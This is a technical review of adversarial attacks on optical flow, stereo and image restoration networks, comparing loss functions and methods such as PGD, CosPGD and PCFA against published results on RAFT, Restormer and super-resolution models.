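All three rows have the same average EPE. An attacker who maximizes the squared loss chooses the second row, which is a poor choice for raising F1-all. If these were errors in a restored image, however, the second row would be the right choice because it would have the lowest PSNR.

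Pixel weights are harder to justify here than in segmentation. An attack on a segmentation model can raise the cross-entropy without changing any label, but the end-point loss is the average EPE itself, and the squared loss determines an image's PSNR. For a small enough step, following the gradient of the unweighted loss therefore damages the score at least as much as following any reweighted one. Weights can help only over many steps, where the network is no longer close to linear, or when the attacker cares about a different score, such as F1-all.

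A fourth loss uses the cosine of the angle between the predicted and target vectors, so their lengths do not affect its value. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues, the two earlier attacks designed for optical flow used this loss. Its gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the prediction, so at the same angle, a predicted motion of 0.5 pixels has 40 times the influence of one of 20 pixels. The angle is undefined if the target is zero motion.

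The supplement *Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Optical Flow Robustness* compares three of these losses in targeted attacks on RAFT, a flow network that repeatedly refines its estimate. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the attacked and clean predictions when the attack clips colours to the valid range.

| Loss | Target: zero motion | Target: reversed motion |
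|---|---|---|
| End-point | 29.1 | 44.1 |
| Squared | 23.0 | 29.1 |
| Angle | 0.0 | 81.4 |

The end-point loss moved the flow further than the squared loss did for both targets, and the order stayed the same under a second method of keeping colours valid. The angular loss had no effect when the target was zero motion. When the target was reversed motion, it moved the flow furthest, by 81.4 pixels, but this is the distance from the clean prediction and doesn't show how close the flow came to the target. A loss that ignores length can push vectors far past the target. The result also depended on how colours were kept valid, since the second method reduced the distance to 40.2 pixels, below the 48.0 of the end-point loss.

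### CosPGD for vectors and colours

CosPGD has to turn a vector of numbers into something like a probability distribution before it can reuse its segmentation weight. In their restoration paper, Agnihotri and colleagues apply softmax to both the output $z_i$ and the reference $r_i$ and use the cosine of the results to weight the pixel's loss:

$$L_{\cos}=\sum_i \cos\big(\operatorname{softmax}(z_i),\,\operatorname{softmax}(r_i)\big)\,\ell_i .$$

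The weight is meant to shift the attack's effort from pixels with a large error to pixels with a small one. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the cosine, as in segmentation. The figures below are independent calculations from the published definition, assuming that the softmax runs over each pixel's components, two for flow and three for colour.

Softmax ignores any amount added to all components at once. For a flow vector $(u,v)$, its output depends only on the difference $u-v$:

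$$\operatorname{softmax}(u,v)=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-v)}},\;\frac{1}{1+e^{\,u-v}}\right).$$

In effect, the weight treats the vector as the logits of a two-class classifier that predicts which component is larger. Unlike the end-point error, it therefore favors particular directions.

| Reference | Prediction | EPE | Untargeted weight | Targeted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
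| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 10.0 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| (0, 0) | (100, 0) | 100.0 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 5) | 5.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (10, 0) | (60, 50) | 70.7 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 14.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the target is zero motion and the model predicts (10, 10). The two softmax outputs are identical, so the targeted weight is zero and the pixel contributes nothing to the attack, even though the prediction is 14 pixels from the target. Differentiating through the cosine doesn't help, because one minus the cosine is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Rotating the camera by 45 degrees could change the same motion to (14.1, 0), which would get almost the highest weight possible.

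For a target of zero motion, CosPGD's pixel weight never exceeds 0.293, because the softmax of (0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5) and the cosine of that with any other two-component distribution is at least 0.707. This low maximum is harmless, since PGD's sign step ignores a factor common to all pixels. But wherever the two components of the predicted flow differ by more than about 5 pixels, the weights are nearly equal, as in plain PGD.

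The untargeted weight doesn't track the error well either. With a reference of (10, 0), a prediction of (60, 50) is off by 71 pixels and keeps its full weight, while a prediction of (0, 10) is off by only 14 pixels and gets almost no weight. The weight falls when the prediction reverses the order of the two components, which happens in only some large errors.

The targeted weight may still help near zero motion. A prediction of (0.1, 0) gets a weight of about 0.001, so it hardly influences the update. Under plain PGD with the end-point loss, it would influence the update as much as a prediction 20 pixels from the target. This could explain part of the advantage that Agnihotri and colleagues report for CosPGD in targeted attacks on flow, though it can't explain an advantage at pixels with equal components.

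When colour values lie between 0 and 1, the cosine weight has almost no effect. If the reference is a grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the model outputs (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the weight is 0.9989. It is still 0.67 for pure red and pure cyan, the most dissimilar pair in this range, so no pixel can have more than 1.5 times the weight of another. A black output for a white reference gets the full weight of 1, because the two differ only by an equal shift in all three channels. The squared loss gives a pixel with an error of 0.1 ten times the gradient of one with an error of 0.01, and the cosine weight changes that ratio by only about 0.1%.

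On this reading, untargeted CosPGD on a restoration model is nearly the same attack as PGD. Weights that differ so little can reverse the sign of the step only at colour values where the contributions of different pixels almost cancel. If CosPGD does clearly more damage than PGD in experiments, the cause is probably something else, such as the random start or a detail of the code. The scale of the colour values is one such detail. If they ran from 0 to 255, the cosine for the grey pixel would be 0.58 instead of 0.9989, and the weights would differ much more. The restoration paper clips its images to the range from 0 to 1, which makes this explanation less likely.

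In their package documentation, Agnihotri and colleagues describe arrays arranged by batch, channel and image position, and tell users to switch off one-hot encoding for regression tasks. They don't specify the axis along which the function takes the softmax. If both the softmax and the cosine ran over image positions, each channel would get one weight for the whole picture, so the weighting could not emphasize some pixels over others.

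The difficulty is clearest in disparity estimation, where a model predicts one number per pixel, the horizontal shift between the left and right images of a stereo pair. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the cosine is 1 at every pixel, whatever the size or sign of the error. Untargeted CosPGD is then identical to PGD, while targeted CosPGD has a weight of zero everywhere and can't move the image beyond its random start. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless offers CosPGD for disparity models and allows targeted attacks with a default target of 0, so its code may take the softmax along a different axis from the one the formula suggests.

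### What SegPGD needs

To run SegPGD on numeric outputs, the attacker has to set a threshold for what counts as correct. The documented weighting function for SegPGD accepts regression labels but has no threshold parameter, and the documentation doesn't explain how the function separates correct pixels from wrong ones.

For flow, the 3-pixel limit of F1-all is a reasonable threshold if the attacker wants to raise that score. In the example with errors of 2.5 and 20 pixels, SegPGD's first step would ignore pixel B and push A past the limit, so that both count as wrong. The same rule can weaken an attack on average EPE, because increasing the error of a pixel that is already wrong still raises the average, whereas in segmentation it gains nothing. If an attack moves all 100 pixels of an image to an error of 3.1 pixels and then stops, F1-all is 100% but the average EPE is only 3.1. An attack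 that gives half of the pixels an error of 20 pixels and the rest no error has an F1-all of 50% and an average EPE of 10.

Restoration has no standard threshold for calling a pixel wrong, because neither PSNR nor SSIM counts wrong pixels. A threshold of 0.01 per colour value would mark much of Restormer's output as wrong before the attack began, while 0.2 might leave nearly all of it correct throughout the attack. An attacker could avoid a hard threshold with a weight that shrinks smoothly as the error grows, such as $e^{-\|e_i\|_2/\tau}$. This would reduce the influence of large errors in any direction, as CosPGD's weight is meant to do, but the attacker would still have to choose the scale $\tau$. For average EPE or PSNR, it is also unclear why large errors should lose influence.

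## Attacks on optical flow models

An optical flow model estimates motion by finding where each part of the first frame reappears in the second. An attacker can disturb this matching by changing either frame or both. To change both, the attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each frame or add the same one to both. A shared perturbation does not move between frames, so it might serve as false evidence that the scene is still.

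The meaning of a perturbation budget depends on whether the attack changes one frame or both. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, attacking both frames doubles the number of colour values that may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget that covers both frames together, the attacker can divide the change between them in any proportion, or put all of it in one frame.

### Zero flow and reversed flow as targets

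Flow vectors have no maximum length, so an untargeted attack can keep raising the average end-point error (EPE) by increasing the error at the same few pixels. In a targeted attack, a pixel that has reached its target can't lower the average any further, so the attacker has to reduce the error at other pixels.

The two most common targets are zero flow, which erases all motion, and reversed flow, which is the negative of the model's clean prediction. Zero flow is the same for every scene, which makes it convenient for a perturbation that has to work on many frame pairs. Reversed flow is twice as far from the clean prediction as zero flow is. For RAFT on the KITTI test images, the average distance is 32.4 pixels to zero flow and 64.7 to reversed flow.

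### Patches and bounded perturbations exploit different weaknesses

The first attacks on flow networks used printed patches. In 2019, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues pasted a small coloured disc into both frames and caused large errors far from it. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) traced the effect to the design of FlowNetC, an early network with a correlation layer that compares features of the two frames to find matches. A patch covering 2.1% of the image, placed at the worst position, raised FlowNetC's EPE from 11.5 to 52.7 pixels. The EPE of FlowNetS, a related network without that layer, rose only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels.

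The patches contain repeating patterns. Each piece of such a pattern matches many places equally well, so its motion is ambiguous when seen through a small window. This is called the aperture problem. FlowNetC's features cover only 31 × 31 pixels before the correlation layer, compared with 106 × 106 in RAFT. Schrodi and colleagues confirmed the explanation by drawing a striped patch by hand, without optimisation, which raised FlowNetC's EPE to 46.1. When they widened the window to 103 pixels and improved the training, the same patch raised the EPE only from 10.0 to 13.1.

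A wide window doesn't protect a network from small changes to the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues also ran I-FGSM, another name for the basic iterative method, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) and a step size of 0.002. They could make flow networks predict almost any flow field they chose, including one from a different scene and one in the shape of the number 42. The aperture problem therefore explains why patch attacks succeed, but not why these attacks do.

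Schrodi and colleagues found much less damage from universal perturbations, which have to work on many frame pairs. Small universal perturbations caused no severe drop in accuracy, and they concluded that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker can't access the image stream. But they optimised these perturbations with only five I-FGSM steps, and a stronger attack later suggested that the networks are less robust.

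### How PCFA works

Schmalfuss and colleagues designed the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) to do as much damage as possible within an $\ell_2$ budget. It looks for the perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ of the two frames that bring the attacked flow $\check f$ closest to the target:

$$\min_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\;\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big\|\check f_i-f_i^{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\|_2\le \varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC},$$

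where $I$ is the number of pixels in a frame and $C$ the number of colour channels. The factor $\sqrt{2IC}$ turns $\varepsilon_2$ into a root-mean-square change per colour value, so the setting means the same for images of any size. Most of their experiments use $\varepsilon_2=0.005$, or about 1.3 of the 255 colour steps. For a pair of KITTI frames of 1242 × 375 pixels, the squared changes may then add up to 69.9. That is enough to shift every value by 0.005, or to turn 69 values from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a root-mean-square change more than six times as large, though it forbids such large changes to single values.

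PGD enforces its budget by projection. PCFA instead adds a penalty to the loss for any excess over the budget:

$$\phi = \text{loss} + \mu\,\max\!\big(0,\;\|(\delta_1,\delta_2)\|_2^2-\varepsilon_2^2\,2IC\big).$$

If $\mu$ is large enough, the penalty for exceeding the budget outweighs anything the attacker can gain by it. Schmalfuss and colleagues set $\mu$ to 500,000 for most runs with the end-point loss. The penalty uses squared norms because the plain norm is not differentiable where the perturbation is zero.

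The perturbed frames must also stay valid images. PCFA ensures this with a change of variables that Carlini and Wagner had used against classifiers. For a frame $x_z$, the attacker optimises an unrestricted variable $w_z$ and computes

$$x_z+\delta_z=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_z)+1\big),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. A clean value of 0.5 corresponds to $w=0$, and raising $w$ by 0.02 gives 0.51. Near the ends of the range the curve flattens, and the same step from a clean value of 0.99 adds only 0.0004. The method requires separate perturbations, because $w_z$ fixes the final colours of one frame, while a shared perturbation has to keep two different frames valid. In that case PCFA clips the colours instead.

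Because both conditions are built into the formula, PCFA can use an ordinary optimiser for the search. It takes 20 steps of L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and adjusts its steps accordingly. L-BFGS also uses the sizes of the gradient entries, which I-FGSM discards.

On RAFT and KITTI, PCFA brought the flow to within 3.54 pixels of zero on average, 11% of the initial distance. Clipping instead of changing variables left 3.76 pixels. When the target was reversed flow, the initial distance of 64.7 pixels fell to 18.84 (29%) with the change of variables and 22.48 (35%) with clipping. The squared loss did worse, leaving the flow 7.46 pixels from zero. With reversed flow as the target and clipped colours, the angular loss moved the flow furthest but left it 129 pixels from the target, twice the initial distance, so most of that movement did not help reach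 the target.

PCFA brought the predicted flow closer to zero than I-FGSM did, on all five networks and at every perturbation size. Two differences contribute to this result. I-FGSM divides its budget by the number of steps, so it reaches the edge of the epsilon-ball only at the last step and never searches along it. Schmalfuss and colleagues also ran I-FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ limit but compared the attacks by $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ limit kept I-FGSM from concentrating its changes in a few pixels, as PCFA can. A comparison with PGD under the same $\ell_2$ budget would have separated the effect of the optimiser from that of the norm.

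### One perturbation or two

Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared separate and shared perturbations. The table gives the average distance in pixels to zero flow, with clipped colours and $\varepsilon_2=0.005$. SpyNet and PWCNet estimate flow from coarse to fine, FlowNet2 stacks several smaller networks, and GMA extends RAFT to handle hidden regions better.

| Network | One frame pair, separate | One frame pair, shared | Universal, separate | Universal, shared |
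|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 | 4.16 | 22.03 | 20.49 |
| SpyNet | 4.54 | 5.84 | 14.57 | 14.19 |
| PWCNet | 4.28 | 3.82 | 19.13 | 18.99 |
| RAFT | 3.76 | 5.35 | 28.88 | 28.53 |
| GMA | 3.59 | 4.78 | 28.49 | 27.17 |

When the perturbation had to fool only one frame pair, sharing it between the two frames weakened the attack by 0.9 to 1.6 pixels on four of the networks. On PWCNet, and for all the universal perturbations, the shared version was stronger. Two separate perturbations can be identical, so the search for separate ones must have stopped short of the best solution in those cases. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that training in small batches fits separate perturbations too closely to each batch. The static-pattern explanation doesn't account for the shared version's advantage, since they found the same order with reversed flow as the target.

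### Accurate networks and how far their flow moves

Schmalfuss and colleagues measured robustness by how far an attack shifted the prediction from the clean one, and plotted this against benchmark accuracy. The most accurate networks, RAFT and GMA, were the least robust. SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate, and FlowNet2 and PWCNet lay in between.

The next table shows the same pattern for universal perturbations. It gives how far, in pixels, one shared perturbation computed on training images moved each network's flow on test images. Sintel is a dataset made from an animated film. Schrodi and colleagues measured the clean errors on KITTI's training images. Neither group used networks fine-tuned on KITTI.

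| Network | Clean EPE, KITTI | Shift, KITTI | Shift, Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| PWCNet | 12.55 | 2.99 | 3.38 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 3.52 | 8.44 |
| GMA | not measured | 3.81 | 7.22 |

On KITTI, each more accurate network moves a little further. On Sintel, RAFT and GMA move more than twice as far as the rest.

Part of this pattern comes from using zero flow as the target. An attack that erases all motion moves the flow by the length of the clean prediction, so it moves the flow less when the network predicts little motion. In a later test on KITTI by Agnihotri and colleagues, SpyNet's attacked flow was 9.0 pixels from zero and 5.3 from the clean prediction. By the triangle inequality, its clean predictions average at most 14.3 pixels in length, less than half of RAFT's 32.4. SpyNet gets a better robustness score partly because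 it underestimates motion.

Length doesn't explain all of the difference. When PCFA attacked single frame pairs, RAFT kept about 12% of its predicted motion and SpyNet roughly 30%. SpyNet is still more robust in relative terms, but by less than the pixel distances suggest. The results cover only five networks, which also differ in age and training, so they don't establish that accuracy itself causes fragility.

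On KITTI, perturbations computed on either RAFT or GMA moved the other's flow by 3.2 to 4.0 pixels, but moved the flow of the remaining three networks by at most 1.2 pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that RAFT and GMA, the two more accurate networks, respond to fine patterns that don't affect the others.

These results also weaken the conclusion that an attacker needs the image stream. An attacker could compute universal perturbations on another network without seeing the test images or RAFT's weights. On Sintel, perturbations computed on any of the other four networks shifted RAFT's flow by an average of at least 6.8 pixels, with a root-mean-square change of only 0.005. That shift is large compared with RAFT's clean predictions, which average about 17 pixels on Sintel in the tests of Agnihotri and colleagues, although a few badly damaged scenes could account for much of it. On KITTI,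 the shift of 3.52 pixels is only 11% of RAFT's average motion, which is closer to what Schrodi and colleagues found.

### Changing one object and sparing the rest

An attack that erases or reverses all motion is easy to spot in the output. Koren, Talker and colleagues, in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, tried to change the flow of vehicles and leave the rest of the scene alone. With $T$ for the $N$ pixels of the vehicles, $f$ for the clean flow and $\check f$ for the attacked flow, the attacker maximises

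$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in T}\|\check f_i-f_i\|_1\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{HW-N}\sum_{i\notin T}\|\check f_i-f_i\|_1 .$$

The first sum rewards any change in the flow on the vehicles, so the attack is untargeted within that region. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes change elsewhere, and Koren and colleagues call it the consistency term. Both sums compare the flow with the clean prediction, and the two are identical at the start, so the gradient would vanish. To avoid this, they add a little noise to the clean flow before the first step.

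The attacks perturb only the first frame, because the datasets have object labels only for that frame. Most of the attacks take about two I-FGSM steps, up to an average change of about 1/255. The tests cover five networks, including RAFT, on KITTI.

When Koren and colleagues let the attack alter the whole image, the consistency term reduced the unwanted change outside the vehicles by 60% and increased the change on the vehicles by 60%. This increase shows that the baseline was weak. Without the term, the attacker only maximises the change on the vehicles, so an ideal search would do at least as well there as one that must also protect the background. The baseline took two large steps, which evidently left it far from its maximum, and a longer attack might reduce or remove the 60% gain.

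When they allowed changes only to the vehicle's own pixels, the term had little effect on the vehicle's flow and reduced the error elsewhere by 35%. Such an attack is easier to see in the input, because the same total change is concentrated in fewer pixels. If the car fills a twentieth of the image, the average change per pixel is 20 times as large as when the whole image can be changed.

Koren and colleagues then passed the attacked flow to a system that estimates the time until a collision. They also ran three simple detectors. One shifts the second frame back along the predicted flow and checks how well it matches the first. The other two blur the first frame slightly and check how much the flow changes. For the same detection score, attacks with the consistency term distorted the estimated time up to three times as much as attacks without it.

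### CosPGD against PGD on RAFT

Agnihotri and colleagues tested CosPGD on RAFT with zero flow as the target, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. They compared it with PGD and with a version of SegPGD adapted to flow. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the predicted flow and zero flow, so a lower value means a stronger attack. "Final" is the version of Sintel with effects such as blur and fog.

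| Iterations | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, SegPGD | KITTI, CosPGD | Sintel final, PGD | Sintel final, SegPGD | Sintel final, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.57 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 7.58 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.33 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 5.44 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11.08 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.13 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 7.76 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 7.53 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

CosPGD and PGD perform almost equally after three to five iterations. After 40 iterations on KITTI, CosPGD leaves the predicted flow 4.8 pixels from the target, compared with 7.3 for PGD. On Sintel, the remaining distance is half as large with CosPGD as with PGD. PGD made no progress on Sintel between 20 and 40 iterations, while CosPGD was still improving.

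CosPGD's advantage after more steps is consistent with the tiny weight it gives to pixels whose predicted motion is near the target of zero. After three steps, few pixels are close to the target, so reducing their weight changes little. Later, many are close, and reducing their weight concentrates the update on pixels whose predicted motion is still far from zero. SegPGD does no better than PGD, as expected, because it puts nearly all flow vectors into the same group.

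Agnihotri and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the remaining distances on KITTI. CosPGD brought more pixels very close to zero flow than PGD did, and its largest remaining distance was much smaller. The small maximum is harder to explain from the published formula, which gives no weight to a pixel with equal horizontal and vertical motion, however fast it moves. When a car drives forward, many pixels towards the lower right of the image move roughly this way. Either changes made for neighbouring pixels also bring these pixels closer to zero flow, or the code computes the weight differently from the formula.

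A loss could also put less weight on pixels whose predicted flow is already near the target without using cosine similarity. The squared loss does this, but the largest errors dominate it, and it was weaker than the end-point loss in PCFA. A more useful comparison for CosPGD would be a loss that behaves like the end-point error at large distances and flattens only within about a pixel of the target.

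### What a lower F1-all means

In the untargeted attack on RAFT, CosPGD and PGD had very similar average EPEs on KITTI, but CosPGD had a clearly lower F1-all. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that PGD changes the flow drastically at certain pixels, while CosPGD makes smaller changes at considerably more pixels.

A lower F1-all means only that CosPGD pushed fewer pixels past the error threshold of about 3 pixels. Suppose both attacks reach an average EPE of 10 pixels, with an F1-all of 80% for PGD and 60% for CosPGD. The 40% of pixels that stay below the threshold under CosPGD can add at most about 1.2 pixels to its average, so the other 60% must be off by at least 14.7 pixels on average. The 80% of pixels past the threshold under PGD are off by at most 12.5 pixels on average, so in this example CosPGD concentrates its damage more than PGD does.

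A lower F1-all can indicate a gentler attack if the average EPE is near the threshold. An attack that shifts every prediction by 2.9 pixels has an F1-all of 0%, while one that shifts 29% of them by 10 pixels has the same average and an F1-all of 29%. At higher averages, errors below the threshold are too small to compensate for having fewer errors above it.

Agnihotri and colleagues also offer error maps for four scenes as evidence, and CosPGD's changes look more evenly spread on them. However, they divide each map by its own largest error, so a single extreme pixel darkens the rest of the picture. PGD may well produce more extreme errors at a few pixels and also push the error past 3 at more pixels. A plot of all the errors, like the one they made for the targeted attack, would show which attack spreads its errors more evenly.

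As an untargeted attack, CosPGD thus matches PGD on average EPE but is weaker on F1-all. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge PGD's comparable EPE as a limitation of CosPGD, explaining that an attacker can raise the average just as well through a few large errors.

### The near tie with PCFA

Agnihotri and colleagues also compared CosPGD with PCFA under an $\ell_2$ budget. They ran both attacks for 20 steps on four networks with three random seeds, using PCFA's change of variables. The table shows the distance to zero flow on KITTI, next to the values Schmalfuss and colleagues reported for PCFA with separate perturbations and clipping.

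| Network | CosPGD | PCFA, same test | PCFA, Schmalfuss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMA | 28.69 | 28.67 | 3.59 |
| PWCNet | 19.13 | 18.96 | 4.28 |
| RAFT | 29.09 | 29.17 | 3.76 |
| SpyNet | 9.00 | 9.01 | 4.54 |

The two attacks perform almost equally, and the same holds for reversed flow and for Sintel. On RAFT, both left about 90% of the motion in place, whereas PCFA removed almost 90% of it in the original experiments. Agnihotri and colleagues write that they used the original settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Their PCFA results for RAFT, GMA and PWCNet are close to those of the much weaker universal perturbations in the original study. Something in the set-up, perhaps the budget or the optimisation, probably kept both attacks weak. Since both barely changed the flow, their similar results are little evidence about which is stronger when they work properly.

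The $\ell_\infty$ results are also inconclusive. PCFA left RAFT's predicted flow 3.54 pixels from zero with a root-mean-square change of 0.005, while CosPGD left it 4.8 pixels away with a budget that allows 0.031. The two tests used different images and trained weights, and PCFA may change a single colour value by more than CosPGD's limit of 8/255. Still, PCFA's much smaller overall change suggests that 40 fixed-size steps of CosPGD fall well short of the worst case.

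### Stereo networks, benchmarks and weather

Stereo networks, which estimate the shift between a left and a right image, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Schrodi and colleagues report that Wong, Mundhra and Soatto severely degraded the predictions of such networks by adding imperceptible perturbations to the stereo images. The perturbations did not carry over well to the next moment in the video, so an attacker would have to recompute them as the scene changed. Training on attacked images made the networks more robust.

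The flow networks discussed so far date from 2015 to 2021. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) released code and model weights for testing flow models more systematically. According to *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), the benchmark covers adversarial attacks, common image corruptions and changes of dataset.

Corruptions such as rain can change an image far more than an epsilon-ball allows, but they are not optimized to maximize the model's error. *RobustSpring* (2025) benchmarks flow and stereo models on 20 such corruptions, including noise, blur and weather, applied to the high-resolution Spring dataset. It keeps their effects consistent over time, between the two cameras and with scene depth, as real rain or snow would be. A corruption can also affect the two frames differently, which disrupts matching between them in a way that single-image tests miss. *Towards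 Dependable Optical Flow* and *RobustSpring* both include such frame pairs.

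## Attacks on image restoration models

An attack on an image restoration model adds a perturbation to the degraded image to increase the error in the restored image. Because the output is also an image, some of the perturbation may pass through the network and appear in it. A drop in PSNR under attack therefore shows a weakness in the network only if it is larger than the drop that a copied perturbation could cause.

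### How much damage a copied perturbation can do

Suppose a network adds the perturbation $\delta$ unchanged to the picture it would otherwise have produced. If $e$ is the error of the clean restoration, the mean squared error under attack is

$$\overline{(e+\delta)^2} = \overline{e^2} + 2\,\overline{e\,\delta} + \overline{\delta^2}.$$

At a budget of 8/255, the last term is at most 0.00098, so a perfect restoration with a full-size perturbation copied onto it would score 30.1 dB. Real networks also have their own error. Restormer, which scores 31.99 dB on clean deblurring images, has an average squared error of 0.00063. The middle term depends on whether the two errors point the same way.

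| Case | Root-mean-square error (0–255 scale) | PSNR in dB |
|---|---|---|
| Restormer, no attack | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| Copied perturbation alone | 8.0 | 30.1 |
| Both errors, uncorrelated | 10.3 | 27.9 |
| Both errors, fully aligned | 14.4 | 25.0 |

An attacker who knows the sharp picture can make the perturbation add to the network's own errors by raising every value that the network makes too bright and lowering every value that it makes too dark. Therefore, only a PSNR below about 25 dB proves that Restormer amplifies the perturbation. This limit is approximate because it uses the average PSNR of a test set as the PSNR of a single picture.

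A deblurring model has to amplify some patterns in its input. If blur has reduced a fine pattern to a tenth of its contrast, the model must multiply that pattern by ten to restore it. It would also amplify a perturbation with that pattern tenfold, so a change of 8/255 would become 80/255 and the PSNR would fall to about 10 dB. A denoising model, by contrast, has to suppress fine patterns. *Beware of Aliases* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues, 2024) compared the frequency content of degraded and clean training images. In the upper half of the frequencies, blurred images had less power than their clean versions, noisy images had more, and rainy images were in between. One would therefore expect deblurring models to be easier to attack than denoising models.

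### Super-resolution networks

A super-resolution model enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked eight such networks that enlarge a picture four times in each direction. For comparison, they also attacked bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula with no training. They ran 50 steps of I-FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255.

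The attack maximises the distance between the network's outputs for the attacked and clean images, and the reported PSNR compares the same two outputs. The PSNR therefore does not depend on the network's error on clean images. If the network copied a perturbation of at most 8/255 unchanged into its output, the PSNR would be at least 30.1 dB. In the published formula, the attack starts from the clean image, where this loss has no usable gradient, so the code presumably adds a little noise first.

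On Set5, a test set of five pictures, the attack on the network EDSR with a limit of 8/255 gave a PSNR of 41.37 dB for the input and 17.05 dB for the output. These correspond to root-mean-square changes of 2.2/255 and 36/255, so EDSR amplified the perturbation about 16 times. The input change was only about a quarter of the limit, because each step is a fiftieth of the limit and a colour value reaches it only if its gradient keeps the same sign through all 50 steps. A better optimiser would probably have degraded the output further.

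The next table gives the PSNR in dB on BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, at 8/255. The last column gives the PSNR under the most damaging perturbation that Choi and colleagues computed on one of the other seven networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Trained with a GAN | Direct attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | yes | 9.57 | 15.15 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | no | 14.59 | 22.15 |
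| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | yes | 15.02 | 21.23 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | no | 15.89 | 23.65 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | no | 16.14 | 24.12 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | no | 19.19 | 26.05 |
| CARN | 1.1 | no | 19.40 | 26.82 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | no | 26.66 | 33.51 |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the model against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure and differ only in this training, so the 5 dB gap between them is good evidence that the training objective matters. Choi and colleagues suggest that GAN training trains a network to produce sharp textures, so it also turns small perturbations into texture. Even perturbations computed on other networks reduced ESRGAN to between 15 and 19 dB.

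Smaller networks were generally more robust. This evidence is weaker because the eight networks also differ in design, and a network that adds less detail is less able to amplify a perturbation. Bicubic interpolation restores clean images less well than the networks do, but it was the most robust method and did not amplify the perturbation.

Choi and colleagues also perturbed only the central quarter of each image and measured the damage outside it. The damage spread furthest in ESRGAN, whose output in the untouched region fell below 30 dB in all but one case. A single universal perturbation also worked on many images, though somewhat less well. They computed and tested it on the same images, all of BSD100, so its effect on new images is unknown.

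### Deblurring with and without the blur kernel

A blind deblurring network receives only the blurred picture, while a non-blind one also receives the blur kernel, which describes how the blur spread each point of the scene. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) attacked two networks of each kind. They used a small test set of five faces and five other photographs, blurred with eight kernels. They ran PGD with the Adam optimiser for 250 steps in untargeted attacks and 500 in targeted ones.

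The untargeted attacks use the clean output as their reference, and the targeted attacks use a different image as their target. The table lists the PSNR in dB for the face images, measured against the true sharp image except in the last column.

| Network | Kind | Clean | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 12/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 4/255, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | blind | 26.81 | 11.29 | 8.58 | 9.77 | 26.80 |
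| DeblurGANv2 | blind | 27.13 | 5.65 | 5.23 | 10.26 | 20.57 |
| Deep Wiener | non-blind | 22.91 | 11.65 | 9.10 | 19.28 | 11.31 |
| Learned gradient descent | non-blind | 26.98 | 24.13 | 21.43 | 24.55 | 10.19 |

Under the targeted attack, MPRNet reproduced the attacker's target image as accurately as it normally restores the true image. The attack turned a woman into a baby in one example and an elephant into a tiger in another. Undoing blur requires some amplification, but these changes go well beyond it.

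DeblurGANv2's PSNR of 5.65 dB is worse than a uniform mid-grey image would score. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such an image is off by at most 0.5 at any pixel, so its PSNR is at least 6.0 dB.

The learned gradient descent network was far more stable. If the clean error and the added error are uncorrelated, its drop to 24.13 dB corresponds to an output change of 11/255, less than three times the budget. However, the attack may have been weaker on this network because it was in effect transferred from a slightly different model. The network refines the picture over many steps. Gandikota and colleagues computed the perturbations on a version with 10 steps, because more would have taken too much computation, but tested them on a version with 50.

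They also tried a smaller change, turning the "30" on a speed-limit sign into "90". This worked on both blind networks at 4/255 and on the deep Wiener network at 12/255. The learned gradient descent network's output barely showed the new digits even at 12/255. The non-blind networks were also more robust when the blur was smaller, as expected if inverting a strong blur requires more amplification.

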